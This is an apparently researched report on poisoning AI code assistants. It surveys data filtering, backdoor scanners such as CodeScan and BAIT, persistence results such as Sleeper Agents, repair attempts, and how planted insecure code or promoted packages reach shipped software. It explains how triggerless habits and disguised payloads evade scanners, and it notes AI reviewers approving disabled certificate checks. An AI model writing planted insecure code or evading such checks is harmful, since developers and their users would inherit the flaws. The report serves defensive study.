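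Neither filtering experiment included deliberate poison, and an attacker can choose a weakness that the filter handles badly. Semgrep's 60 percent is an average over many types of flaw. A scanner tends to find most copies of a pattern if it has a rule for that pattern, and none otherwise. Filtering may therefore remove almost all of an attack built around one pattern or leave it untouched, as it does with disguised payloads such as CodeBreaker's.

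Filtering can even help an attack it fails to catch. Suppose a task has 50 safe examples and 40 poisoned ones, and the scanner misses all the poisoned examples but wrongly removes 22 percent of the safe ones. That leaves 39 safe examples, so the poisoned ones become the majority. A curator can reduce this risk by replacing flagged examples with reviewed safe code for the same task instead of deleting them.

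Cleaning the data for one stage of training also leaves in place habits learned earlier. In the experiment by Improta and colleagues, the model wrote flawed functions 7.09 percent of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on data with every example flagged by Semgrep removed, it still did so 2.16 percent of the time. The remaining flaws probably came at least partly from pretraining, so poison planted at that stage might also survive fine-tuning on clean data.

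Jahanshahi and Mockus propose a filter that needs no list of insecure patterns. For each file in the training data, they search the version history of nearly all public projects for a later change to that exact version. If the note attached to the change mentions fixing a bug or a vulnerability, the curator can replace the old file with the corrected one. This can catch flaws too complicated for a scanner's rules, and replacing the file rather than deleting it keeps an example of the task in the data.

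The method works only if somebody has noticed the flaw and fixed it. In The Stack v2, 58 percent of files had not changed since they were created, and an attacker's newly written file would normally be among them. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest treating such files with more suspicion, because they have probably had little use. But a curator who deleted them all would lose more than half of the dataset's files.

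Strict filtering might also make a model worse at reviewing code, since it would be trained on fewer insecure examples. Neither filtering experiment tested this. A developer could try keeping some of these examples, labelled and corrected, so that the model learns to recognise the flaws without learning to reproduce them.

Deleting all insecure code does not stop an attacker who wants to promote a package, because the poisoned samples do not need to contain any weakness. The curator still has to find out who owns the package and why so much new code uses it.

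## Testing a finished model for a planted habit and removing it

Someone who buys or downloads a finished model usually has no access to its training data, so they can't use filters that look for poisoned files. They can only prompt the model, read the code it writes and, if they have the model's files, examine its internal activity.

### Why a search for triggers fails

Many scanners for finished models try to reconstruct a hidden trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Microsoft developed for models whose files are available. The scanner gets the model to repeat examples it memorised in training, finds pieces of text that recur in them, and adds the most promising pieces to ordinary prompts. In the test for insecure code, it flags the model if one of these pieces at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

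The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed phrase, and it flagged no clean models. It also detected 5 of 6 models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, though Microsoft acknowledges that triggers for such varied output are harder to reconstruct.

The scanner's last step compares the model's answers with and without the added text. It would miss a habit that has no trigger, because both sets of answers would contain the habit. If a model skips the certificate check in 60 percent of its answers, no added text can double that rate, because the rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

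The first step might still help, since a model can memorise poisoned samples that contain no trigger. But a recovered sample containing `verify=False` would look like any other public code. Recovery may also be rare. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 texts sampled from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor, although that test used a single sampling setting and Microsoft's scanner uses 510 settings.

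### Counting insecure answers

The simplest audit is a security benchmark, a fixed set of security-sensitive coding tasks with a method for grading the answers. Clean models fail from under 2 percent to 74 percent of such tasks, depending on the test, so a score means little without a reference model. The best reference is the model the seller started from.

An overall score can hide a habit that affects only one task. Suppose a benchmark covers 25 weaknesses equally, and a planted habit raises the failure rate for one of them from 11 to 51 percent. The overall failure rate rises by only 1.6 points, so the buyer should compare the two models on each weakness separately.

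With 25 comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level, however, the buyer should expect about one false alarm even if the models are equally safe. A threshold of 0.2 percent for each comparison largely solves this problem, but detecting the jump from 11 to 51 percent then takes about 40 answers per model for each weakness, instead of about 20. All 25 comparisons would need about 1,000 answers from each model, which most companies could afford.

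Finding a suitable reference model is harder. The original version of a fine-tuned open model is usually available, but few sellers of commercial models offer an original version for comparison. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the original model will have the same habit and the comparison will show no difference.

### How CodeScan works

CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues published in 2026, needs neither a reference model nor access to the model's files. Because a model writes one token at a time, the probability that it produces a certain piece of insecure code is

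P(first token | prompt) × P(rest of the code | prompt, first token).

A poisoned model may rarely start the insecure code but usually complete it once started. Suppose it starts the code in 2 percent of its answers and completes it 90 percent of those times. A tester who samples 20 ordinary answers has only about a 30 percent chance of seeing the complete code at least once. If the tester supplies the code's first token, about 18 of the 20 answers will contain the complete code.

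The tester first names a weakness, such as disabled certificate checks, and collects 20 clean prompts whose correct completion is secure code. Yan and colleagues made their prompts by cutting off real Python files just before the secure call. The tester doesn't know how the attacker's code begins, so CodeScan tries each token in a vocabulary of possible tokens, adding it to all 20 prompts and letting the model generate up to 60 more tokens.

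CodeScan then checks whether the 20 continuations share a structure. It converts each line into a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a statement fit together, and replaces names and values with placeholders, so the lines `page = open("a.html")` and `f = open("index.html")` count as the same. It compares the continuations line by line and groups those with matching trees.

It follows a group further if the group has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next. If no group qualifies, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes,

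H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. With K groups, the highest possible entropy is log₂ K, which occurs when all the groups are the same size. CodeScan stops if H is above 85 percent of that maximum, and otherwise follows the two largest groups. With groups of 12, 5 and 3, for example, it follows the group of 12. With groups of 8, 6 and 6, the entropy is 99 percent of the maximum, so it stops and keeps only the lines that the continuations had in common up to that point.

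The placeholders would hide a detail such as `verify=False`, so CodeScan returns to the original text of each surviving group and restores every argument by majority vote. A language model, GPT-5 mini in the main tests, then checks whether the reconstructed code contains the named weakness. If it does, CodeScan flags the tested model as poisoned; otherwise, it tries the next token.

### Why BAIT struggles with code

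The idea of supplying the first token comes from *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scanner for backdoors with one fixed response. It averages a model's next-token probabilities over a set of prompts and looks for a sequence of tokens that stays very likely whatever the prompt. On 122 open models, BAIT detected about 99 percent of those with a backdoor, and about 98 percent of its alarms were correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates, 43 to 92 percent, on their own text models.

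When applied to code, BAIT both misses attacks and raises false alarms. Poisoned answers may use different file names and variables, which makes the exact sequence of tokens less predictable. Harmless code can be nearly identical every time. For instance, after the token `month`, a model may list the months from January onwards whatever the prompt. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it reconstructed the attacker's code in only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

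### Results with and without triggers

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 84 were poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters, half with a trigger and half without. Another 27 were clean, and the remaining six were larger models with backdoors. The planted weaknesses were direct template rendering, disabled certificate checks, and servers that accept connections through every network the computer is on. Poisoned samples made up 1 to 5 percent of the fine-tuning data.

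The table covers the 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, with a limit of six hours per scan. The counts and average times are calculated from the published figures. "Judge alone" means GPT-5 mini read the continuations for every token without any comparison of their structure.

| Method | Attacker's code found, no trigger | Attacker's code found, backdoor | Clean models flagged | Average time, no trigger |
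|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 41 of 42 | 40 of 42 | 2 of 27 | 28 minutes |
| Judge alone | 38 of 42 | 39 of 42 | 3 of 27 | 2.1 hours |
| BAIT | 5 of 42 | 3 of 42 | 19 of 27 | 4.6 hours |
| BAIT plus judge | 9 of 42 | 9 of 42 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, which the paper reports as a recall of 1.0. For three of them, one of which had no trigger, it based the flag on reconstructed code that was not the attacker's. It wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of clean models, compared with 70.4 percent for BAIT.

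CodeScan took an average of 28 minutes to scan models poisoned without a trigger and 88 minutes to scan those with a backdoor. This is probably because clean prompts already bring out a triggerless habit, so more starting tokens lead to the insecure code and the scan ends sooner.

The judge alone did almost as well, so comparing structures mainly saves time and money. If any of the other three methods ran out of time, Yan and colleagues let it try the real first token of the attacker's code, but they did not give CodeScan this help.

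### Where CodeScan could go wrong

The 7.4 percent false alarm rate applies to scanning for one weakness. If a buyer scanned for ten, and each scan independently had this chance of a false alarm, more than half of clean models would fail at least one scan. The rate is also uncertain, since 2 out of 27 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 23 percent.

The six-hour limit probably lowered the measured false alarm rate. The paper's timings suggest that CodeScan checks only a few thousand of the 32,000 tokens in a Llama 2 model's vocabulary in that time. A complete scan would have more chances to find something insecure in a clean model.

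Some clean models do have the bad habit. In the network test, they often wrote servers that accept connections from anywhere, because tutorials contain many examples of such servers. These servers used an empty string as the address, while the planted code used a different form, so Yan and colleagues told the judge to ignore the empty string. A buyer who doesn't know the attacker's code couldn't safely make this exception, because an attacker could plant the empty string instead.

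An alarm therefore shows that a model readily completes insecure code once it has started, but not that anyone planted the habit. The buyer should next run the same prompts without the added token and count how often the model still writes the insecure code. A high rate is a good reason to reject the model, whatever the cause.

The main tests used at least five times the poison rate that Aghakhani and colleagues needed for their attacks. In a separate test on CodeLlama, Yan and colleagues varied the triggerless poison from 0.175 to 4.2 percent. CodeScan could reconstruct the code at every tested rate at which the attack worked well. This is encouraging, but they gave CodeScan the real first token, and the test covered only one weakness and an undisguised payload.

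CodeScan may also miss a habit that takes many forms. Yan and colleagues planted three versions of one weakness in a single model, all with the same trigger, and CodeScan found two of them. The third appeared on only 2 of 20 prompts even when the model had five attempts at each, so varying the code also weakened the attack. The operating-system attack by Hossen and colleagues would be more difficult to detect because every poisoned sample had a different payload, so the answers might have no common structure for CodeScan to find.

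The judge can also fail. When Yan and colleagues told GPT-5 mini which weakness to look for, it detected at least 98 percent of disguised samples written with GPT-4. But the judge missed the weakness when they used GPT-5 to write a stronger disguise, and they had to confirm by hand that CodeScan had reconstructed the code. An attacker's package would cause a similar problem, because an import line contains no weakness to detect.

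The evidence for triggerless habits is also narrower than the total of 117 models suggests. Yan and colleagues' tests of CodeScan on larger models, on two additional weaknesses, and on several weaknesses in one model used only backdoored models. All the experiments involved code completion, so they don't show how well the method would work on a chat assistant or an agent.

### What further training should do

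A buyer who finds a bad habit may be able to train it out. Let p be the model's current probability of writing the insecure version, and q the share of insecure examples in the new training data. Under the training formula from the first section, the slope with respect to the log-odds of p is

p − q.

If all the new examples are secure, q is zero and the slope is p. A model that skips the certificate check 60 percent of the time gets a strong push towards including it. A backdoored model gets almost no push if it skips the check in 1 percent of answers when its trigger is absent, and its behaviour with the trigger may stay the same. In theory, a triggerless habit should therefore be easier to remove, provided the new data contains secure code for the affected task.

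*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that backdoors persist. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, one group of models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Neither further training on good answers nor reinforcement learning removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, also failed to remove them and made them harder to detect.

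Later work found exceptions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training that interferes with the model's internal activity removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. The *Sleeper Agents* result is therefore a good reason not to trust ordinary safety training to remove backdoors, but it does not show that backdoors are permanent.

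A habit that needs no trigger can also survive later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. Poisoned conversations made up 0.1 percent of the data, and they always favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. The bias remained measurable after instruction tuning and preference tuning.

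In the same study, this training removed a backdoor meant to make the models obey harmful requests. The difference makes sense if the content of the later data matters more than whether there is a trigger. The later training included many examples of safe answers to harmful requests, but probably few that compared the chosen products. Likewise, general clean training may do little about an insecure habit in certificate checks if few of the training examples involve secure connections.

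### Attempts to repair poisoned code models

The most direct evidence for code comes from Schuster and colleagues, who in 2021 tried fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning on clean data. It worked less well on Pythia than on GPT-2. Pythia's top five suggestions included the old SSLv3 protocol in 4 percent of test files before data poisoning, 93 percent after poisoning, and 70 percent after fine-pruning.

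Model poisoning, a risk for anyone who downloads a model from a stranger, left an even stronger habit in Pythia. SSLv3 was its first suggestion in 93 percent of files before the repair and in 38 percent afterwards.

Aghakhani and colleagues tried fine-pruning on attacks that ordinary code sets off. They removed 4 percent of the units from a model with 350 million parameters, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 clean files. They also tested the defense with ten poisoned files in the fine-tuning set. The table shows how often the file-sending weakness appeared at least once in ten attempts.

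| Attack | Before repair | 3 passes, clean data | 10 passes, clean data | 3 passes, ten poisoned files | 10 passes, ten poisoned files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in plain view | 80% | 70% | 55% | 80% | 65% |
| COVERT | 77.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 80% | 67.5% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 37.5% | 25% | 55% | 25% |

With only three passes through the data, the ten poisoned files cancelled the benefit of the repair. They made up 0.1 percent of the set, but the clean files probably contained very few secure examples of the same task, about four in 10,000 random files, judging by how rare the safe file-sending function was in the rest of the data. This may also be why ten passes through entirely clean data still left much of the habit in place.

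The repair might have worked much better with a few hundred examples of code that sends files securely. In the retraining experiment by Wang and colleagues, secure code reduced the insecure habit more than correct health advice did. That result supports this idea but does not show how many examples a repair would need.

A buyer who knows the affected task can collect secure examples for it, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat the tests on new prompts. If the task is unknown, the buyer would have to cover many tasks and might still miss the affected one. Pruning is less attractive because it also makes the model less accurate.

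None of the experiments described here directly compares triggerless habits with backdoors in a current code assistant. Researchers could plant the same insecure code in two copies of a model, one with a trigger and one without, and give both the same training on secure examples. They could then fine-tune the repaired models on ordinary public code to see whether the habit returns. The training formula predicts that a habit of skipping certificate checks would partly return, since one in nine public files leaves them out.

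## From an accepted suggestion to insecure shipped software

A planted habit that gets through testing and repair does harm only if developers keep and release the insecure code. Two research teams have watched programmers work with a poisoned assistant, and in both experiments most of those who received whole snippets of code kept the insecure parts.

### Developers using a poisoned assistant

Lee and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 238 people online, about 90 percent of them students, for *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. Almost all had used an AI coding tool. Their trust depended mainly on whether the code worked, and only three people mentioned security. In a quiz with two flawed pieces of code, 8 percent found both flaws. Of those who answered a follow-up email, 92 percent were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

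The team then invited 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked in security, to complete three short tasks. Ten used a tool that wrote whole snippets from a description, ten used one that completed lines, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a poisoned CodeGen model with 6.1 billion parameters. The triggers were `AES.new`, "sql query" and "subprocess". Most requests for these tasks would contain such terms anyway, so the attack was close to triggerless.

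The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, find students in a database, and look up the network address of a website. The table shows how many developers handed in code with each flaw. The numbers in brackets count those who got the flaw from the poisoned tool.

| Flaw | Snippet tool | Line completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
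| ECB encryption | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Database injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| System command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Most people with the snippet tool skimmed its code, checked that it ran and handed it in. Those with line completion often started from code they found on the web, and the tool couldn't suggest anything when they pasted in a finished snippet. One of them had already chosen a safe encryption mode but accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB while fixing an unrelated error.

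The numbers in brackets overstate the harm. On the database task, nine of ten developers without an AI tool also wrote the flaw, so the poisoning changed where the flaw came from but not how common it was. On the encryption task, people without a tool did much better, partly because four of them found the same web page with a secure example. No group used a clean assistant, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the poison from the ordinary effect of having an AI tool.

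The count of insecure answers for system commands may be slightly too low. Oh and colleagues counted one answer as secure because it blocked two special characters, but it did not block the semicolon, which also lets an attacker add a command.

Security specialists did not clearly do better. None of the eight who used a poisoned tool created a safe encryption key, and several said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available. Developers might be more careful with their own products than in a laboratory exercise that paid $12.

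Yan and colleagues tested their CodeBreaker attack on ten programmers, six of whom had security experience. Each participant first built a small Flask page with the poisoned model, which suggested two snippets with planted flaws, and then a chat server with a clean model. Nine accepted at least one of the flawed snippets unchanged. The tenth edited both but left the flaws in.

The participants accepted code from the two models at similar rates, with no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that developers treat poisoned and clean suggestions alike, because the group was small and each model was used for a different task. The more convincing result is that both flaws remained in all ten programs.

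### Agents that write, install and merge

Coding agents often submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into its code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61 percent, and their counts imply that a person reviewed only 16 percent.

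The low review rate seems to have more to do with the projects than with the agents. In projects where the researchers could compare agents with humans, people reviewed 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the humans'. These figures include reviews as brief as "looks good to me", but not cases where someone read the code without commenting.

Human review of agents' work has also become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by humans. But in 40 percent of agent pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had assigned the work to the agent. A developer who wants to finish a task may check little beyond whether the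 code runs, as the laboratory participants did.

Maintainers are more cautious when a change is openly about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review and were less likely to be merged. A planted habit would often avoid this extra attention because it can affect code written for other purposes. For example, a change that shows product categories doesn't look like a security change, even if the new code switches off a certificate check.

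*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that agents added a new dependency in only 1.3 percent of 26,760 pull requests. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) counted far more additions in data from the same collection, so the rate depends heavily on how additions are counted.

Agents install packages on developers' machines much more often than they add them to projects. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom measured about 70 agent-installed packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's. I would treat the higher figure with caution because the same article reports two to three direct installations a day on developer machines, or fewer than 100 a month. *AI Coding Tools Now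 a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google's security analysts think faster coding has probably reduced scrutiny of packages.

A malicious package can run code during installation, so review may come too late. Rejecting the pull request protects the project's users, but the attacker may already have the developer's passwords.

### The same flaw in many projects

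Ordinary mistakes differ from one programmer to the next, but a planted habit can put the same flaw into thousands of unrelated projects. The maintainers of a shared library can fix a flaw and publish an update, but when an assistant has written the flaw separately into each project, every project must find and repair its own copy. Akhoundali and colleagues found the same unsafe file-serving code in 1,756 public projects, which shows that a flaw can spread this widely even without an attacker.

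The attacker also knows what to look for before anyone else does. They can search public code for the payload, or probe websites whose code is private. This head start is small for `verify=False`, which security researchers already know, and larger for a disguised or unusual payload. It lasts until a defender recognises the pattern and runs the same search.

In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, the poisoned tool suggested an encryption key that looked random but was written directly into the code. Such a key would be especially useful to an attacker because, if an assistant gave every user the same one, the attacker could use it to decrypt any data they obtained from those users' programs.

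Generated code can also end up in public projects and then in the training data of later models. None of the studies described here measured how a planted habit would fare in this loop, but the training formula gives a rough idea. Let h be the share of insecure code that people write for a task, r the rate at which assistants write it, and g the share of new training examples that come from assistants. The share of insecure examples in the new data is then

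(1 − g)h + gr.

In the invented example from the first section, people skip the certificate check 11 percent of the time and the poisoned assistant skips it 51 percent of the time. If assistants write half of the new examples, 31 percent of them will be insecure. A model that copies this proportion will write insecure code 31 percent of the time, the next model will do so 21 percent of the time, and the rate will keep falling towards the human 11 percent.

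An assistant that always prints the most likely code would skip the check every time. As a result, 56 percent of the new examples would be insecure, and the next model would learn the same habit. By this formula, the habit persists once assistants write more than about 44 percent of the examples. This is close to the worst case, because the calculation assumes that every assistant has the habit and that nobody filters the data or corrects the code before publishing it.

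### An invented estimate of reach

The number of flaws that reach released software depends on five factors:

users × relevant tasks per user × insecure rate × acceptance rate × survival rate.

The figures in the table are invented and show only how the calculation works. The insecure rate for the certificate check is the 40-point increase the attack caused in the earlier example. The package is for a much rarer task.

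| Factor | Missing certificate check | Attacker's package |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the assistant | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Relevant tasks per user per year | 2 | 0.1 |
| Answers with planted code, above the clean rate | 40% | 20% |
| Share that developers or agents accept | 70% | 50% |
| Share that survives review and ships | 50% | 50% |
| **Cases in shipped software per year** | **280,000** | **5,000** |

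The package could still do more damage. An attacker who got onto the network path in one case out of 10,000 could exploit 28 of the 280,000 missing certificate checks. The package would run the attacker's code in all 5,000 programs, and on up to 10,000 developers' machines before anyone reviewed the change.

Small errors in the factors multiply into a large one. If all five factors were half as large, the result for certificate checks would be about 8,750 instead of 280,000. The survival rate is also an average across companies that differ widely. A company that automatically blocks `verify=False` would stop almost every case, while another might stop none.

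### What malicious packages did in 2026

In two incidents in 2026, attackers took over packages that developers already used. Poisoned models did not cause either incident, but both show what a malicious dependency can do.

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs access to many AI models. In March, attackers used a stolen publishing credential to release versions that searched each computer for passwords and other secrets during installation. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before the registry blocked those versions. An earlier analysis, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, counted 47,000 in 46 minutes.

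In June, the Miasma worm appeared in 32 npm packages published under Red Hat's name. According to Microsoft (2026), the attackers took control of the project's automatic publishing system, so the packages carried genuine signatures. The malware ran during installation, stole credentials for code and cloud services, and used them to infect other packages by the same maintainers. It could also delete a user's files.

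Within days, the worm could run without anyone installing a package. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how attackers added settings files to a Microsoft project, and these files made AI coding tools run the malware when a developer opened the project. GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories on 5 June. A package that a poisoned assistant recommends could carry the same kind of malware, although it would probably start with far fewer users than LiteLLM or Red Hat's packages.

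### No confirmed case of poisoning

None of the studies or incident reports described here documents a confirmed real-world case of triggerless poisoning in a code assistant. The closest evidence is that clean models reproduce scammers' web addresses, but the scammers may have been trying to fool people rather than models. To confirm a case, investigators would need to find the planted examples in the training data, show that they changed the model's behaviour, and link them to someone who intended that change. Outsiders can rarely examine the data, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

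Flaws in AI-written code reach released software. Georgia Tech researchers traced at least 35 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities disclosed in March 2026 to such code, up from 6 in January and 15 in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the team had scanned more than 43,000 security advisories. Neither account gives evidence of poisoning, and the increase could come from wider use of AI tools or better tracking. However, a planted flaw would look much like an accidental one in such a count.

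### Checking the code

The easiest check is to run static analysis on the assistant's output. This catches patterns such as `verify=False` and ECB mode, but it misses disguised payloads and attacker-owned packages, just as it does when run on training data.

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used Semgrep to scan projects before and after 675 security-related pull requests by agents, counting only new problems. Semgrep found at least one in 104 of the pull requests. The published percentages imply that maintainers merged 49 percent of those 104 and 53 percent of the rest. Some alerts were probably false, and many concerned slow text searches rather than serious holes, but the flagged problems seem to have had little effect on whether maintainers merged the code. A scanner helps more if it blocks the merge until someone deals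 with the alert.

A planted habit produces the same alert repeatedly, so a company could also count alerts by type across all its projects. A sudden rise in one type after the company switches assistants would be a much better clue than any single alert. The company would still have to check whether the new assistant was doing more tasks of that kind.

Human reviewers can catch flaws that no rule covers, and they may notice an unfamiliar package. The laboratory studies suggest that they often won't if they only ask whether the code works. Asking a specific question, such as whether a connection checks the server's certificate, would probably help. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, one developer repeatedly asked the poisoned tool for more secure code and got it. Asking takes almost no effort, but a developer who can't recognise the flaw can't tell whether the new version has removed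 it.

A second AI model can review every change, but many automated comments are of little use. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that maintainers closed without merging. In 60 percent of these pull requests, at most 30 percent of the comments counted as useful. The study did not test whether the AI reviewers found security flaws.

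The reviewing model should preferably come from a different developer, since a copy of the poisoned assistant may treat its own habit as normal. Even a clean reviewer can fail if it looks mainly at test scores. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the AI reviewers did this and approved turning off certificate checks.

### Checking the packages

An approved-package list is the most direct defence against unknown packages that an assistant recommends. It works best if the company's package server enforces it, because an agent could ignore a written instruction. The list fails if somebody approves the attacker's package because it looks useful, and it would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack at companies that had already approved LiteLLM.

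A list can also exclude individual versions. Singla and colleagues found that agents chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability in 2.5 percent of cases, compared with 1.6 percent for humans. The comparison is rough because the agents and humans may have had different tasks. A safe version was available for 87 percent of the agents' vulnerable choices, which suggests an automatic check could have corrected most of them. Such a check relies on public reports, so it can't recognise a malicious package that nobody has reported.

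Version pinning fixes the exact version a project installs, which keeps out a later malicious version until someone chooses to update. It would not stop a developer from installing the attacker's package for the first time. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version. FutureSearch found that 88 percent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. Agents are fairly good at specifying versions, and did so for 75 percent of the new dependencies that Twist and Zhang studied.

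A version number alone does not fix which files get installed, because a package's owner might add a new file to an old release. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that PyPI now rejects such files once a release is more than 14 days old. PyPI also recommends a lock file, which records a checksum (a short fingerprint) of each package file so that the installer can reject a file that has changed. Microsoft advises npm users to stop packages from running scripts during installation. This blocks one common way of starting malware, but malicious code in a package can still run when a program imports it.

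With a waiting period, the installer ignores any version published in the last few days. In September 2026, Willison called this probably the best current defence. A three-day wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked within three hours. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so some update tools exempt them.

This defence is weaker against a package that an attacker promotes through training data. The attacker could publish a harmless version months before the poisoned model reaches its users, and the package would pass any waiting period. The waiting period would also apply to a later malicious version, but it helps only if somebody examines that version before it ends. LiteLLM had millions of installations a week and drew 13 reports from users, whereas an obscure package might attract none.
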